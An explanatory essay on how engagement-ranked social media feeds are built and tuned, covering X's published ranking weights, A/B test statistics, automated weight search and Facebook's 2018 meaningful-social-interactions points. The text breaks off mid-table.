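# Product teams, A/B testing and the harms of engagement ranking

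## How a social media feed is ranked and what the firm can change

Social media services such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X show each user a feed, a stream of posts that software selects and orders for that person. Most of the large services use engagement ranking. The software estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each post, and places the posts with the highest expected engagement near the top. When staff propose a change to this software, they run an A/B test, giving the change to a random sample of users and comparing them with users who do not have it. They use the result to decide whether to launch the change, which means giving it to all users.

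Researchers, journalists and former employees have argued for years that this way of working spreads outrage and misinformation and encourages compulsive use. To judge whether they are right, one has to know which parts of a feed machine learning determines and which staff set by hand.

X, known as Twitter until 2023, offers the clearest view of how a feed is ranked because it has published much of the code behind For You, its default feed. Its January 2026 release showed the formula but left out the numbers in it, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The release of 13 August 2026 included them, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Some Slashdot readers doubted that the public code matches what runs on X's servers, and outsiders have no way to check. X also kept private the systems that use Grok, its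 AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

When a user opens the feed, X's system first gathers a pool of candidate posts. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the service with two neural networks. One turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. The posts whose numbers best match the user's join the pool. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, according to the documentation for X's code (X, 2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the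 pool at a few thousand posts. The system keeps 50 after scoring and sends 35 to the user.

Scoring begins with the prediction model, the learned part of the system. X uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and gives it the user's engagement history and the candidate posts. For each post, the model predicts the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it, and so on. JOPR reports about sixty such predictions, a few of which are quantities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The predictions for a post don't depend on which other posts are in the pool.

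X's model learns what makes a post likely to draw a reply from the record of what users did. In training, a program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) until its probabilities fit that record. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, meaning that staff no longer specify which properties of a post or a user matter.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes descriptions of its feeds that outline a similar design. The predictions listed in Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* include how likely a user is to scroll past a post without engaging. The signals listed for that prediction include the average time the user spends on each post and how often the user has scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week.

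A set of probabilities does not put posts in order. Some posts will probably get a like and almost certainly no reply, others the reverse, and to compare them the firm needs a rate of exchange between likes and replies. The ranking formula supplies one:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each w is the ranking weight for that action. Weights are positive for likes, replies and shares, and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. JOPR found that the August code stored the weights as plain constants in a configuration file.

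Antipov's (2026) Russian news report on the release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the weights. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, a tap on "not interested" −43.2 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will take that action, so the formula does not count reports. Commentators had divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Reports are also on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

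Several adjustments follow the sum. According to JOPR, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and further posts fall towards a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. To give new accounts a chance to be seen, one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can rise to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. A last step spreads out similar posts. Visibility filters then remove deleted posts, spam and violent material. Antipov notes that some posts X has labelled as possible spam stay visible to the author's followers but are not recommended to strangers. A rule that lowers a post's place without removing it is called a demotion. Staff write the multipliers and the rules, but the labels that trigger them often come from other learned models, so this stage also combines learned and hand-set parts.

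### Who sets the weights

Judging by X's successive releases, people still set the weights even though the learned part of the ranking has grown. The table compares the 2023 weights with those of August 2026. The 2023 figures come from PostEverywhere, a software vendor, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the same numbers for likes, reposts and replies.

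| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 list also gave its largest positive weight, 75, to a reply that the post's author then engages with. This list replaced Twitter's original weights on the public code site, Landian News reports. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media, gives a reply the same weight as 27 reposts. If the centre used the original list, as seems likely, Twitter halved the reply weight.

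JOPR describes a change after the August release that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. A post that the user is unlikely to reply to gains almost nothing, because the extra weight multiplies a small probability.

In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with an AI model, tracked the weight for "not interested" from August to early December 2026. It went from −43.2 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and then −55.72. The first two changes each made the weight exactly 10% more negative. It looks like somebody chose that round step, since a procedure that fitted the weights to data would be unlikely to produce exactly 10% twice in a row.

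Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. If X doubled every weight, every score would double and no post would move. Mick gives the weight of a like as 0.5 in August and 0.708 in the latest release. A predicted "not interested" therefore offset 86.4 predicted likes in August and 78.7 in early December. The penalty shrank relative to a like, although its weight grew by more than a quarter.

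### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of changing one weight. A user's pool contains a friend's holiday photo and a post attacking a local politician. The prediction model gives the photo a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and the attack a 6% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. The firm raises the weight of a comment from 1 to 10 and keeps the weight of a like at 1.

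| Post | Score with comment weight 1 | Score with comment weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Attack on politician | 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 | 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 |

The photo leads by two to one at first and trails clearly afterwards. If w is the comment weight, the two scores are equal when 0.20 + 0.01w = 0.06 + 0.04w, so w is 0.14 ÷ 0.03, or about 4.7. Any comment weight above that puts the attack on top. The prediction model's parameters, predictions and accuracy are the same in both columns.

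A weight that staff set in an afternoon can also change later versions of the model through users' behaviour. Users now see more attacks and fewer photos, and the firm trains the next version on records of how they respond. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argues that data matters much more than code here, because two different algorithms trained on the same data behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports a related complaint from experts, who found X's publication of little use while the data behind the AI remained unclear.

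### Training and the selection loop

Engineers call a process an optimizer if it searches among alternatives for the one that does best on some measure. A social media firm runs two such processes, and people arguing about "the algorithm" often confuse them.

Training automatically adjusts the prediction model's parameters to reduce the gap between predicted and actual behaviour. People choose the data and the design of the network, but nobody approves the individual adjustments. Training also does not use the ranking weights, so a model predicts replies equally well whether the ranking formula multiplies its prediction by 5, 13.5 or 0.

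The selection loop searches among versions of the product. Staff repeatedly propose a change, run an A/B test and keep the change if it does well on the goal metric. This is the number they are supposed to raise, and it is often an engagement metric such as comments, sessions or time spent. The change may be a new weight, a demotion, a notification or the colour of a button. A firm can also test one prediction model against another, so the result of training can itself be a candidate in the selection loop.

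X's code contains traces of this activity. JOPR found a mechanism that sorts pairs of posts and viewers into a hundred stable groups, so that X can withhold a share of them for an experiment; the share is currently zero. The code also contains a complete alternative scoring method, which X has built, tested and switched off. Mick reports another unused option, which X labels "negativity". It is a 70% cut for strangers' posts that draw more than seven reposts per hundred likes or far more link clicks than usual. The public code does not include X's reason for leaving it off.

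Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study in which X's For You feed treated outrage as a sign of interest and filled up with posts that provoked it. One explanation is that the learned model caused this because it learned, without explicit instruction, which posts would anger a particular user and so get a response, using patterns too fine for any employee to have written down or even noticed. The other explanation is that the model only predicted responses correctly, and the harm came from people who decided that a response should add to a post's score whether it was angry or pleased, and who kept each change that produced more responses.

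The central question about engagement ranking is whether training or the selection loop produces the harm, because the remedies differ. If the harm comes from what the model has learned, engineers need different training data or different prediction targets. If it comes from the selection loop, the firm would have to change what it measures and what it agrees to launch. Without those changes, a better model may increase the harm, since it would optimize the same goal metric more efficiently.

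### The staff and the 2021 leak

At a firm such as Facebook, a product team of managers, engineers and designers owns one part of the service and proposes most changes to it. Data scientists design the A/B tests and interpret the results. The integrity team works to reduce misinformation, abuse and other harmful content, often by proposing to rank it lower in the feed. Executives set the company's goals and settle disputes over launches, including disputes over changes that would make the feed safer but reduce engagement.

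Outsiders know how these groups dealt with one another largely because of Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had worked on integrity. In 2021 she copied a large collection of internal research, presentations and staff discussions and gave it to the Wall Street Journal, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. The Journal began publishing its Facebook Files series that September. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes a later Washington Post analysis, based on internal documents and interviews with employees, of how Facebook's weights for emoji reactions, videos and subject matter had changed over the years. One recorded change was Facebook's 2018 decision to give comments many times the weight of likes.

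## How live experiments decide which ranking changes ship

Staff decide whether to launch a proposed ranking change based largely on a few measured differences between the two groups of users in an A/B test.

### One test from proposal to launch

Before testing a ranking change on users, such as a higher weight on predicted comments, engineers usually check it against recorded data. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) describes how Facebook did this for its News Feed. A simulator replayed past sessions under new weights, and the existing prediction models estimated how many comments or clicks the reordered posts would draw. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the results of live tests, but they exaggerated the effects, and the error grew as the new weights moved further from the old ones. Letham and Bakshy thought this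 was probably because the simulator ignored the limits on people's time and attention. Such a check can weed out bad ideas, but the team still needs to test the rest on real users.

In the live test, software randomly assigns some users to a treatment group, which gets the new weight, and others to a control group, which keeps the old one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in all other respects, including those the firm has never measured. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the new weight caused the difference.

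When the test ends, analysts average a metric over each group and subtract. Take an invented test with a million users in each group. The control group spends 30.00 minutes a day on the app and the treatment group 30.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely users vary around the average, is 60 minutes, because some people stay for hours and many barely open the app. The standard error of the difference, meaning how much it would typically vary if the firm reran the test with new random groups, is

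SE = √(2σ²/n) = √(2 × 60² ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 0.085 minutes

where σ is the standard deviation and n the number of users per group. Analysts report a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured difference. Here it runs from 0.08 to 0.42 minutes. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of tests. This one excludes zero, so the analysts call the gain statistically significant.

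The same formula tells a team how many users it needs before it starts. Teams commonly want an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the change really has an effect of size δ. For that, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the interval plus 0.84 for the 80%. Setting δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which people round to

n ≈ 16σ²/δ² users per group.

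If the standard deviation is twice the mean, as in the example, a team needs about 640,000 users per group to detect a 1% change. Detecting a 0.1% change takes about 64 million per group, because an effect a tenth the size requires a hundred times as many users.

Real gains often fall between those sizes or below them. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) presents Google engineers' new design for the model that ranks videos on YouTube. According to the full text, reproduced in Southbridge Research's *Trying to understand this paper*, the best version of the model raised the time people spent watching recommended videos by 0.45% in live experiments, and a correction for people's habit of clicking whatever is at the top of the list added 0.24%. LinkedIn's engineers reported in *LiRank* (2024) that showing members some less certain choices, so that the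 system could learn from their reactions, raised daily active users by 0.06%. The table applies the rule to these gains, again assuming a standard deviation twice the mean.

| Change | Measured gain | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, new model design | 0.45% | 3.2 million |
| YouTube, correction for position | 0.24% | 11 million |
| LinkedIn, less certain choices | 0.06% | 178 million |

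Firms can use fewer users than this if they run the test longer or adjust for what each person did before it began, since both reduce the variation. Even so, Letham and Bakshy wrote that a single test can need millions of users, and that this limits how many tests a firm can run at once. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes automated testing on an industrial recommendation system, where the new version gets 10% of live traffic in each round and the control group gets an equal share. For a service with 100 million users, that is 10 million per group, enough to reliably detect a change of about 0.25%.

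The product team looks for a gain in its goal metric and checks that guardrail metrics do not get worse by more than a set limit. Letham and Bakshy treat guardrail metrics as constraints. In their example, a team maximizes Facebook's measure of meaningful interactions while keeping other engagement and "ecosystem-related" outcomes within bounds.

How much protection a guardrail gives depends on how precisely the firm measures harm and on whether it requires evidence of harm to block a change or evidence of safety to ship one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm surveys 20,000 users in each group and that 10% of the control group say the app makes them lose sleep. The confidence interval on the difference is then about 0.6 percentage points either way. If the firm blocks a change only when the survey shows a significant worsening, a change that really raises the share to 10.4%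 will get through about three times in four. If the firm instead requires the survey to show that the share has risen by less than half a percentage point, it will reject a completely harmless change about six times in ten, because the survey is too small to rule out a rise of that size. A team under pressure to launch has a reason to prefer the first rule.

At the launch review, staff look at all of these results and decide what to ship. They seldom follow a fixed rule. Letham, Karrer and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, wrote in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) that when a choice can have lasting effects, teams often prefer to pick the winning version by hand, weighing the gain in the objective against the constraints and the uncertainty in both. The results narrow the options, but staff still decide how much of one metric to give up for another, and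 they consider only the metrics that somebody chose to include in the test.

### From company goals to team metrics

The goal metric usually comes from higher up in the company. Evidence about how this worked at Meta emerged in February 2026, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before a jury in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, alleged that Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube had hooked her as a child, which both companies denied. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the trial was the first of three bellwethers, or test cases, for a much larger group of lawsuits.

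Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising the time people spent on the app by double-digit percentages. Eleftheros Typos' *«Δεν παραπλάνησα το Κογκρέσο»*, a Greek report that draws partly on Reuters, compares the emails with Zuckerberg's 2024 statement to Congress that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximizing time spent. Zuckerberg replied that Meta once had such goals but had since changed its approach, and he denied that his testimony had been inaccurate.

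Other documents applied the goal to particular age groups. WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes one with a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, although the app's minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old. *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* (Block and Sulkin, 2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, once made the total time teenagers spent on the app a company goal.

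A goal such as "12% more time" is too broad for most teams to test against. The team that works on comments can hardly move total time within a two-week experiment, and other teams' changes obscure whatever effect it has. So firms give teams narrower metrics that respond quickly and that they expect to lead to the company's goal. LinkedIn's feed team, for example, maximized "viral actions", the share of visits to the feed in which a member liked, commented on or shared something. In *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems*, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) justified this choice by its effects, which ranged from more visits later on to more revenue. YouTube's engineers judge changes by a hierarchy of metrics, with one for the part of the service they are working on and another for YouTube as a whole.

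In Meta's defence, Zuckerberg said it had dropped this kind of target. "I didn’t want the teams to have specific goals around time," he said, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. Most of the documents that stressed time spent dated from 2017 or 2018. But in a 2022 performance review, Mosseri wrote that his main goal was to keep Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) describes another 2022 document that set "milestones" for average daily use of Instagram, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Lanier also showed the jury a document in which Mosseri named passing TikTok on time spent as his personal "stretch goal". Zuckerberg said that milestones were not goals, only what Meta expected to see if it did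 good work, and that time was one of the few ways to measure itself against competitors.

The distinction between a goal and a forecast matters because a forecast of 46 minutes affects the feed only if staff use it to decide which changes to launch. From reporters' accounts of the testimony, it is unclear whether Instagram's teams did so. Removing time spent from a team's written goals also has a limited effect if the replacement metric, such as sessions or shares, usually rises with time spent.

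Zuckerberg's other argument was that people do more of something when it is valuable to them. Reviewers who rely on engagement to decide launches have to infer the reverse, that more use means more value. That inference fails whenever people do more of something they would rather do less of. Zuckerberg also told the court it was a misconception that more time is always better for Meta's profits, since people who have a bad experience would have little reason to come back. That would give Meta a reason to care whether people value the extra use, but a product team would still need a way to tell in a two-week test.

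Going from 40 to 46 minutes is a rise of 15%. If Instagram got there entirely through launches that each added 0.1%, it would need about 140 of them, or nearly one a week for three years, and no single launch would look important.

### How small launches add up

A long series of small launches can change something that nobody intended to change. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm's staff keep proposing changes, and each one slightly affects both engagement and the share of users who say they lose sleep because of the app, which starts at 10%. Across all the proposals, the effect on that share averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The two effects have a correlation of 0.3, so proposals that raise engagement also tend slightly to raise the share of users losing sleep. The firm ships only the proposals that raise engagement.

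The proposals that ship are not a random sample. If effects on engagement follow a normal distribution around zero, the positive ones lie on average 0.798 standard deviations above the middle (0.798 is √(2/π)). The correlation carries 0.3 of that over to the harm:

expected harm per launch = 0.3 × 0.798 × 0.1 ≈ 0.024 percentage points.

Under the rule, detecting an effect of that size takes about 25 million survey answers per group. After 100 launches, though, the share of users losing sleep would be expected to rise by 2.4 percentage points, from 10% to about 12.4%. The actual increase would vary by about one point because of chance.

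Inspecting the launches one by one would reveal nothing suspicious. About 40% of them would have reduced the harm, and the other 60% would have increased it by amounts too small to show up in the survey. The average proposal was harmless, but sleep drifted downward because the firm rejected the half of the proposals that would have improved it by an average of 0.024 points each, leaving launches that worsened it by the same average amount. This could happen without anyone at the firm wanting worse sleep or even knowing about it.

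If the correlation were zero, the total would still move about a point in either direction by chance, but more launches would not push it steadily upward. If the correlation were negative, the same launch rule would improve sleep. Much of the argument over engagement ranking is therefore about the size and sign of this correlation, which outsiders rarely get to see. The 0.3 used here is only an illustration.

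A guardrail changes the outcome if it can measure the harm well. If the firm surveys 20,000 users per group and blocks any proposal that shows a significant worsening, it blocks only about 4% of the proposals that raise engagement, and the expected harm after 100 launches is still about 2.1 points. If it could instead record lost sleep for every user in a test with a million people per group, the same rule would block more than a quarter of those proposals, and harm would fall by nearly two points over 100 launches instead of rising. Firms can easily count likes and minutes for every user, but they can't do that for sleep or regret, and some harms don't appear in this kind of test at all.

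### Measurement noise and the winner's curse

So far the example has assumed that the firm knows each proposal's true effect on engagement. In practice it measures that effect with error. According to Letham and colleagues, the error in live tests of systems like Facebook's is about as large as the effect. One reason is that a few people account for much of the activity, which heavily skews the data.

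Choosing changes by noisy measurements makes the chosen ones look better than they are. A change can come out on top because it is good or because its treatment group happened to contain more heavy users, and the winners include a disproportionate number of the lucky ones. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If true effects average zero, the best estimate of a change's true effect is

measured effect × τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

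where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error of the test. When the two are equal, the formula cuts every measured gain in half. A team that launches ten changes, each measured at +0.2%, should expect to have added about 1% in total, although its launch reports add up to 2%.

The noise also reduces the drift in the sleep example, because the firm is now selecting partly on luck, which is unrelated to sleep. With error as large as the effects, the correlation between measured engagement and harm drops from 0.3 to about 0.21, and the expected harm falls to 0.017 points per launch, or 1.7 points after 100 launches.

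A firm might instead ship only statistically significant gains. In the example, about 8% of proposals would then pass, instead of half. Each launch would carry more harm, about 0.039 points, because proposals that clear the higher bar tend to have larger true effects on engagement. But over 1,000 proposals, the strict rule would add about 3 points of harm in total, compared with more than 8 under the lenient one. The amount of drift therefore depends on how many ideas a firm can produce and test as well as on how it judges them, and firms have been automating both.

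### Automated search over ranking weights

Testing one weight at a time is slow, and the weights interact, since the best weight for comments depends on the weight for likes. In 2018 LinkedIn's engineers replaced manual tuning with a program. Agarwal and colleagues gave each item in the feed a score of the form

score = P(viral action) + x₁ × P(engaged session) + x₂ × P(job application)

where each P is a predicted probability and an engaged session is a visit in which the member is active on the feed. The program searched for the values of x₁ and x₂ that produced the most viral actions while letting the other two metrics fall by no more than 1%. It used Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a running estimate of how likely each setting is to be the best and tries settings in proportion to those odds. A member's identification number determined which weights ranked that member's feed, so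 different people had slightly different feeds at the same time. Once an hour the program updated its estimates from what people had done and shifted more members towards the settings that were working. It also kept trying some settings purely at random, because otherwise it could settle on a good setting and miss a better one.

The engineers reported that 36 hours of this search produced better trade-offs than the best weights found in seven days of manual tuning, and saved developers a lot of time. New weights reached members through the hourly update, without a separate launch decision for each set. The search also had to continue as conditions changed. *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking* (KDnuggets, 2020), a later LinkedIn article on balancing clicks against more active responses, explains that the click weight "cannot remain static".

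Facebook took a related approach called Bayesian optimization. Its engineers wrote the task as

maximize f(x), subject to c₁(x) ≥ 0, …, c_J(x) ≥ 0

where x is a set of weights, f is the goal metric and each c is the margin by which a guardrail metric stays within its limit. The program tests some settings and fits a statistical model that predicts the results of untested settings from those of similar ones. For each prediction it also estimates how uncertain it is. It then tests the settings with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far that satisfies every constraint. That leads it to try both settings that look good and settings about which it knows little.

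Letham and colleagues first showed the method on an earlier stage of a ranking system, the part that gathers posts for the prediction model. They tuned six numbers, starting with 31 settings spread across the range. The program then proposed three more, and one of those beat both the existing system and everything in the initial batch while meeting the constraint. Settings that did better on the goal metric usually did worse on the constraint metric, with a correlation of about 0.78 in magnitude. The engineers did not name either metric, and the constraint may not have measured a harm. But the result shows that a goal metric and a guardrail can conflict much more than in the sleep example.

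Two years later Letham and Bakshy used the method on the News Feed's ranking formula, which Facebook called the value model. In one search the program tuned 13 weights and rules under three constraints. It started with 20 live tests and 100 simulated ones and ended with 40 live and 160 simulated. Most of the initial settings broke at least one constraint, and none of the rest were better than the weights staff had already tuned by hand. After two rounds of search, the program had found significantly better settings. Four other searches, with 10 to 20 weights and three to five constraints, had similar results.

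In both Facebook papers, the program found its best settings near the edge of what the constraints allowed. This happens because, when the goal metric and a guardrail conflict, a good optimizer will use any slack in the guardrail to raise the goal. The search therefore tends to use as much of a 1% limit as it can, though the manager who set the limit may think of it as a worst case. If each new search measures its 1% against the feed that the previous search produced, ten searches could lower a metric by almost 10% without breaking the rule. A firm can prevent this by comparing each result with a fixed older version of the feed.

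Some ranking systems still relied on manual tuning rather than automated search. YouTube's 2019 system combined its predictions by weighted multiplication, and engineers adjusted the weights by hand to balance engagement, such as clicks and watch time, against satisfaction, such as likes and survey answers. They had reason to distrust purely offline methods because offline and live results often disagreed, according to Southbridge Research's copy of the paper.

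By 2024 YouTube had gone further than tuning and replaced the formula with a learned one. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, wrote that most deployed systems, including those of Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video app Kuaishou, combined predictions with a simple formula and used automated search to set its weights. Their own system instead learns how much future satisfaction to expect if a user clicks on a video and how much to expect if the user leaves the page without clicking. It orders videos by

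[P(click) ÷ (P(click) + P(leave))] × (expected value after a click − expected value after leaving)

so a video ranks high if people who look at it are more likely to click than to leave, and if clicking leads to a better future than leaving. YouTube launched the system fully after live experiments.

This moves work from the selection loop into training, where a program adjusts the weights between objectives and so learns the trade-offs that staff used to write into the formula. People still choose the primary objective and the minimum acceptable level of each of the others. They also decide how to measure long-term satisfaction, and every later step depends on that choice.

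### Agents that propose and test changes

Since early 2026, firms have published accounts of systems in which AI agents, programs built on large language models, do much of the work that engineers used to do in the loop. YouTube's is the best documented. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes agents that propose changes to the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. A fast loop tests the changes on recorded data, and a slow loop runs live A/B tests on the promising ones. The engineers compared the results with every launch on the same part of YouTube in the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements were better than 64% of the manual launches on the metric for YouTube as a whole, and better than 73% on the metric for that part of the service. The larger advantage on the narrower metric is consistent with a system that optimizes it closely, but could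 have other causes.

Other teams have automated more of the process. *AgentX* (2026) describes a production system that generates ideas for a recommendation service, writes the code, evaluates the results and uses them to improve its own agents. The paper presents human engineers as the bottleneck between an idea and a launch. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that handles everything from the initial research to a packaged candidate without supervision, while engineers decide which candidates enter a live test and which go out to all users. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes an agent for a search service, where people likewise remained in charge of the objective, the final review and the online experiment. The agent increased the number of searches by 0.23%, and several of its changes used designs the team had never tried.

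In these two systems, people still decide what to launch, but agents produce the candidates. In the sleep example, if agents let a firm test three times as many proposals of the same kind under the same launch rule, it reaches 100 launches, and the expected 2.4 points of harm, in a third of the time. Better proposals could increase both the gain and the harm from each launch, as long as the correlation stays at 0.3. The supply of users limits the number of extra tests to some extent, because each live test needs millions of them. The firm can also use the extra capacity to look for changes that raise engagement without harming sleep, but only if somebody has made sleep one of the metrics the agents have to satisfy.

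## Facebook's 2018 change to meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of the staff who ran its main feed, the News Feed, from showing people relevant posts to getting them to interact more with friends and family. The staff would judge changes to the feed by meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of likes, comments, reshares and similar actions. The documents that Haugen leaked cover the problem behind the new goal, the choice of weights, the test results and the complaints from publishers and political parties.

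### The fall in engagement in 2017

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. So did what staff called "original broadcast" posts, in which people wrote about their own lives, for example when a dog died. Those posts had been declining for years despite the company's attempts to stop it. Staff feared that people would eventually leave Facebook, according to Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

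Mosseri (2016), who managed Facebook's News Feed at the time, had already announced an update that would show people more posts from friends and family. In that announcement, *Building a Better News Feed for You*, he still described the feed's goal as showing people the most relevant stories.

A Facebook data scientist wrote in a 2020 memo that the teams who studied the fall in engagement "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams concluded that the growing amount of video and other professionally made material was probably part of the problem.

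Another employee suspected that ranking itself had caused the decline. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin summarize this employee's May 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee argued that ranking leaves almost no downside to accepting a friend request, because the software will rarely show you posts from a friend you have little in common with. People then collect friends they barely know and share less of their personal lives. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, new ranking weights would leave the cause in place. But the selection loop can run without a diagnosis, because an A/B test can show that a change raises comments even if no one knows why they fell.

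### The public reason and the internal one

Zuckerberg said publicly that the change was meant to improve users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media on Facebook, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with one another. He presented the change as a sacrifice, writing that he expected "the time people spend on Facebook and some measures of engagement" to go down. Mosseri told CNN that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent compared with meaningful interactions.

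In internal memos and training videos, Facebook gave a second reason for the change, to reverse the decline in comments and other engagement and get people to post more. In one training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave the business reason that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

The two reasons are compatible, since staff thought too much passive viewing was bad for both users and the company, and Zuckerberg said he expected the change to be good for the business in the long run. Still, he told the public to expect lower engagement while his staff were trying to raise the kinds of engagement they were most worried about.

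*Ranking by engagement* (2023), an essay on how platforms choose their metrics, gives an economic reason for preferring comments to time spent. It argues that executives care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, but that engagement also has a value of its own. When someone comments on a friend's post, the friend gets more out of the service, and an experiment that measures only the commenter's behaviour misses that benefit. Firms will therefore accept a small loss of retention in a test in exchange for more engagement.

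Nobody had to choose between helping users and helping the business as long as a change did both, but within months Facebook's staff faced that choice in India.

### How staff chose the points

The News Feed's managers adopted the goal in November 2017 and wanted the metric ready by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's 2021 CNN report on the leaked documents, describes an internal note of 21 December that explains how staff developed the metric. Its writers asked how they could use rigorous research to decide, in little over a month, how much a comment should count relative to a like.

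In a survey, more than 69,000 people in five countries reported which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, to estimate how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The value assigned to a comment therefore depended partly on how much it encouraged people to post again, which was one of Facebook's aims. As Metz describes them, neither the survey nor the experiments measured well-being.

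For the first half of 2018, staff settled on this scale:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an invitation | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 30 or 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that an event RSVP was worth 30 points, while Metz reports 15. A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Shorter comments earned less. For messages and reshares, a photo or video was also enough. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post analysis of the same documents, reports that a comment of a single full stop counted for 15 times as much as a like until September 2020.

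Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If interactions between friends counted in full, the points varied about threefold with the relationship and thirtyfold with the type of interaction. A stranger's five-word comment earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. This emphasis was the opposite of what people had told Facebook in the survey.

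The points also did not depend on what people wrote, so five words of abuse earned the same 30 points as five words of condolence. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that Facebook's research looked limited because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

### A goal metric that was also a ranking formula

Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a system for measuring success, which would make MSI a goal metric. But a goal metric of this kind also implies a ranking formula. When the software shows someone a post, the expected number of points from that person's response is

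expected points = c × [1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(significant comment) + …]

where c is the closeness multiplier and each P is a prediction from the learned model. Apart from c, this is a ranking formula with the points as its weights. A team that wants more MSI will drift towards those weights even if nobody copies them over from the metric.

Facebook's real points can be applied to the invented example of the friend's holiday photo and the attack on a politician. The photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while the attack has a 6% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. All the comments are long enough to count as significant.

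| Post | Points before closeness | Multiplier | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
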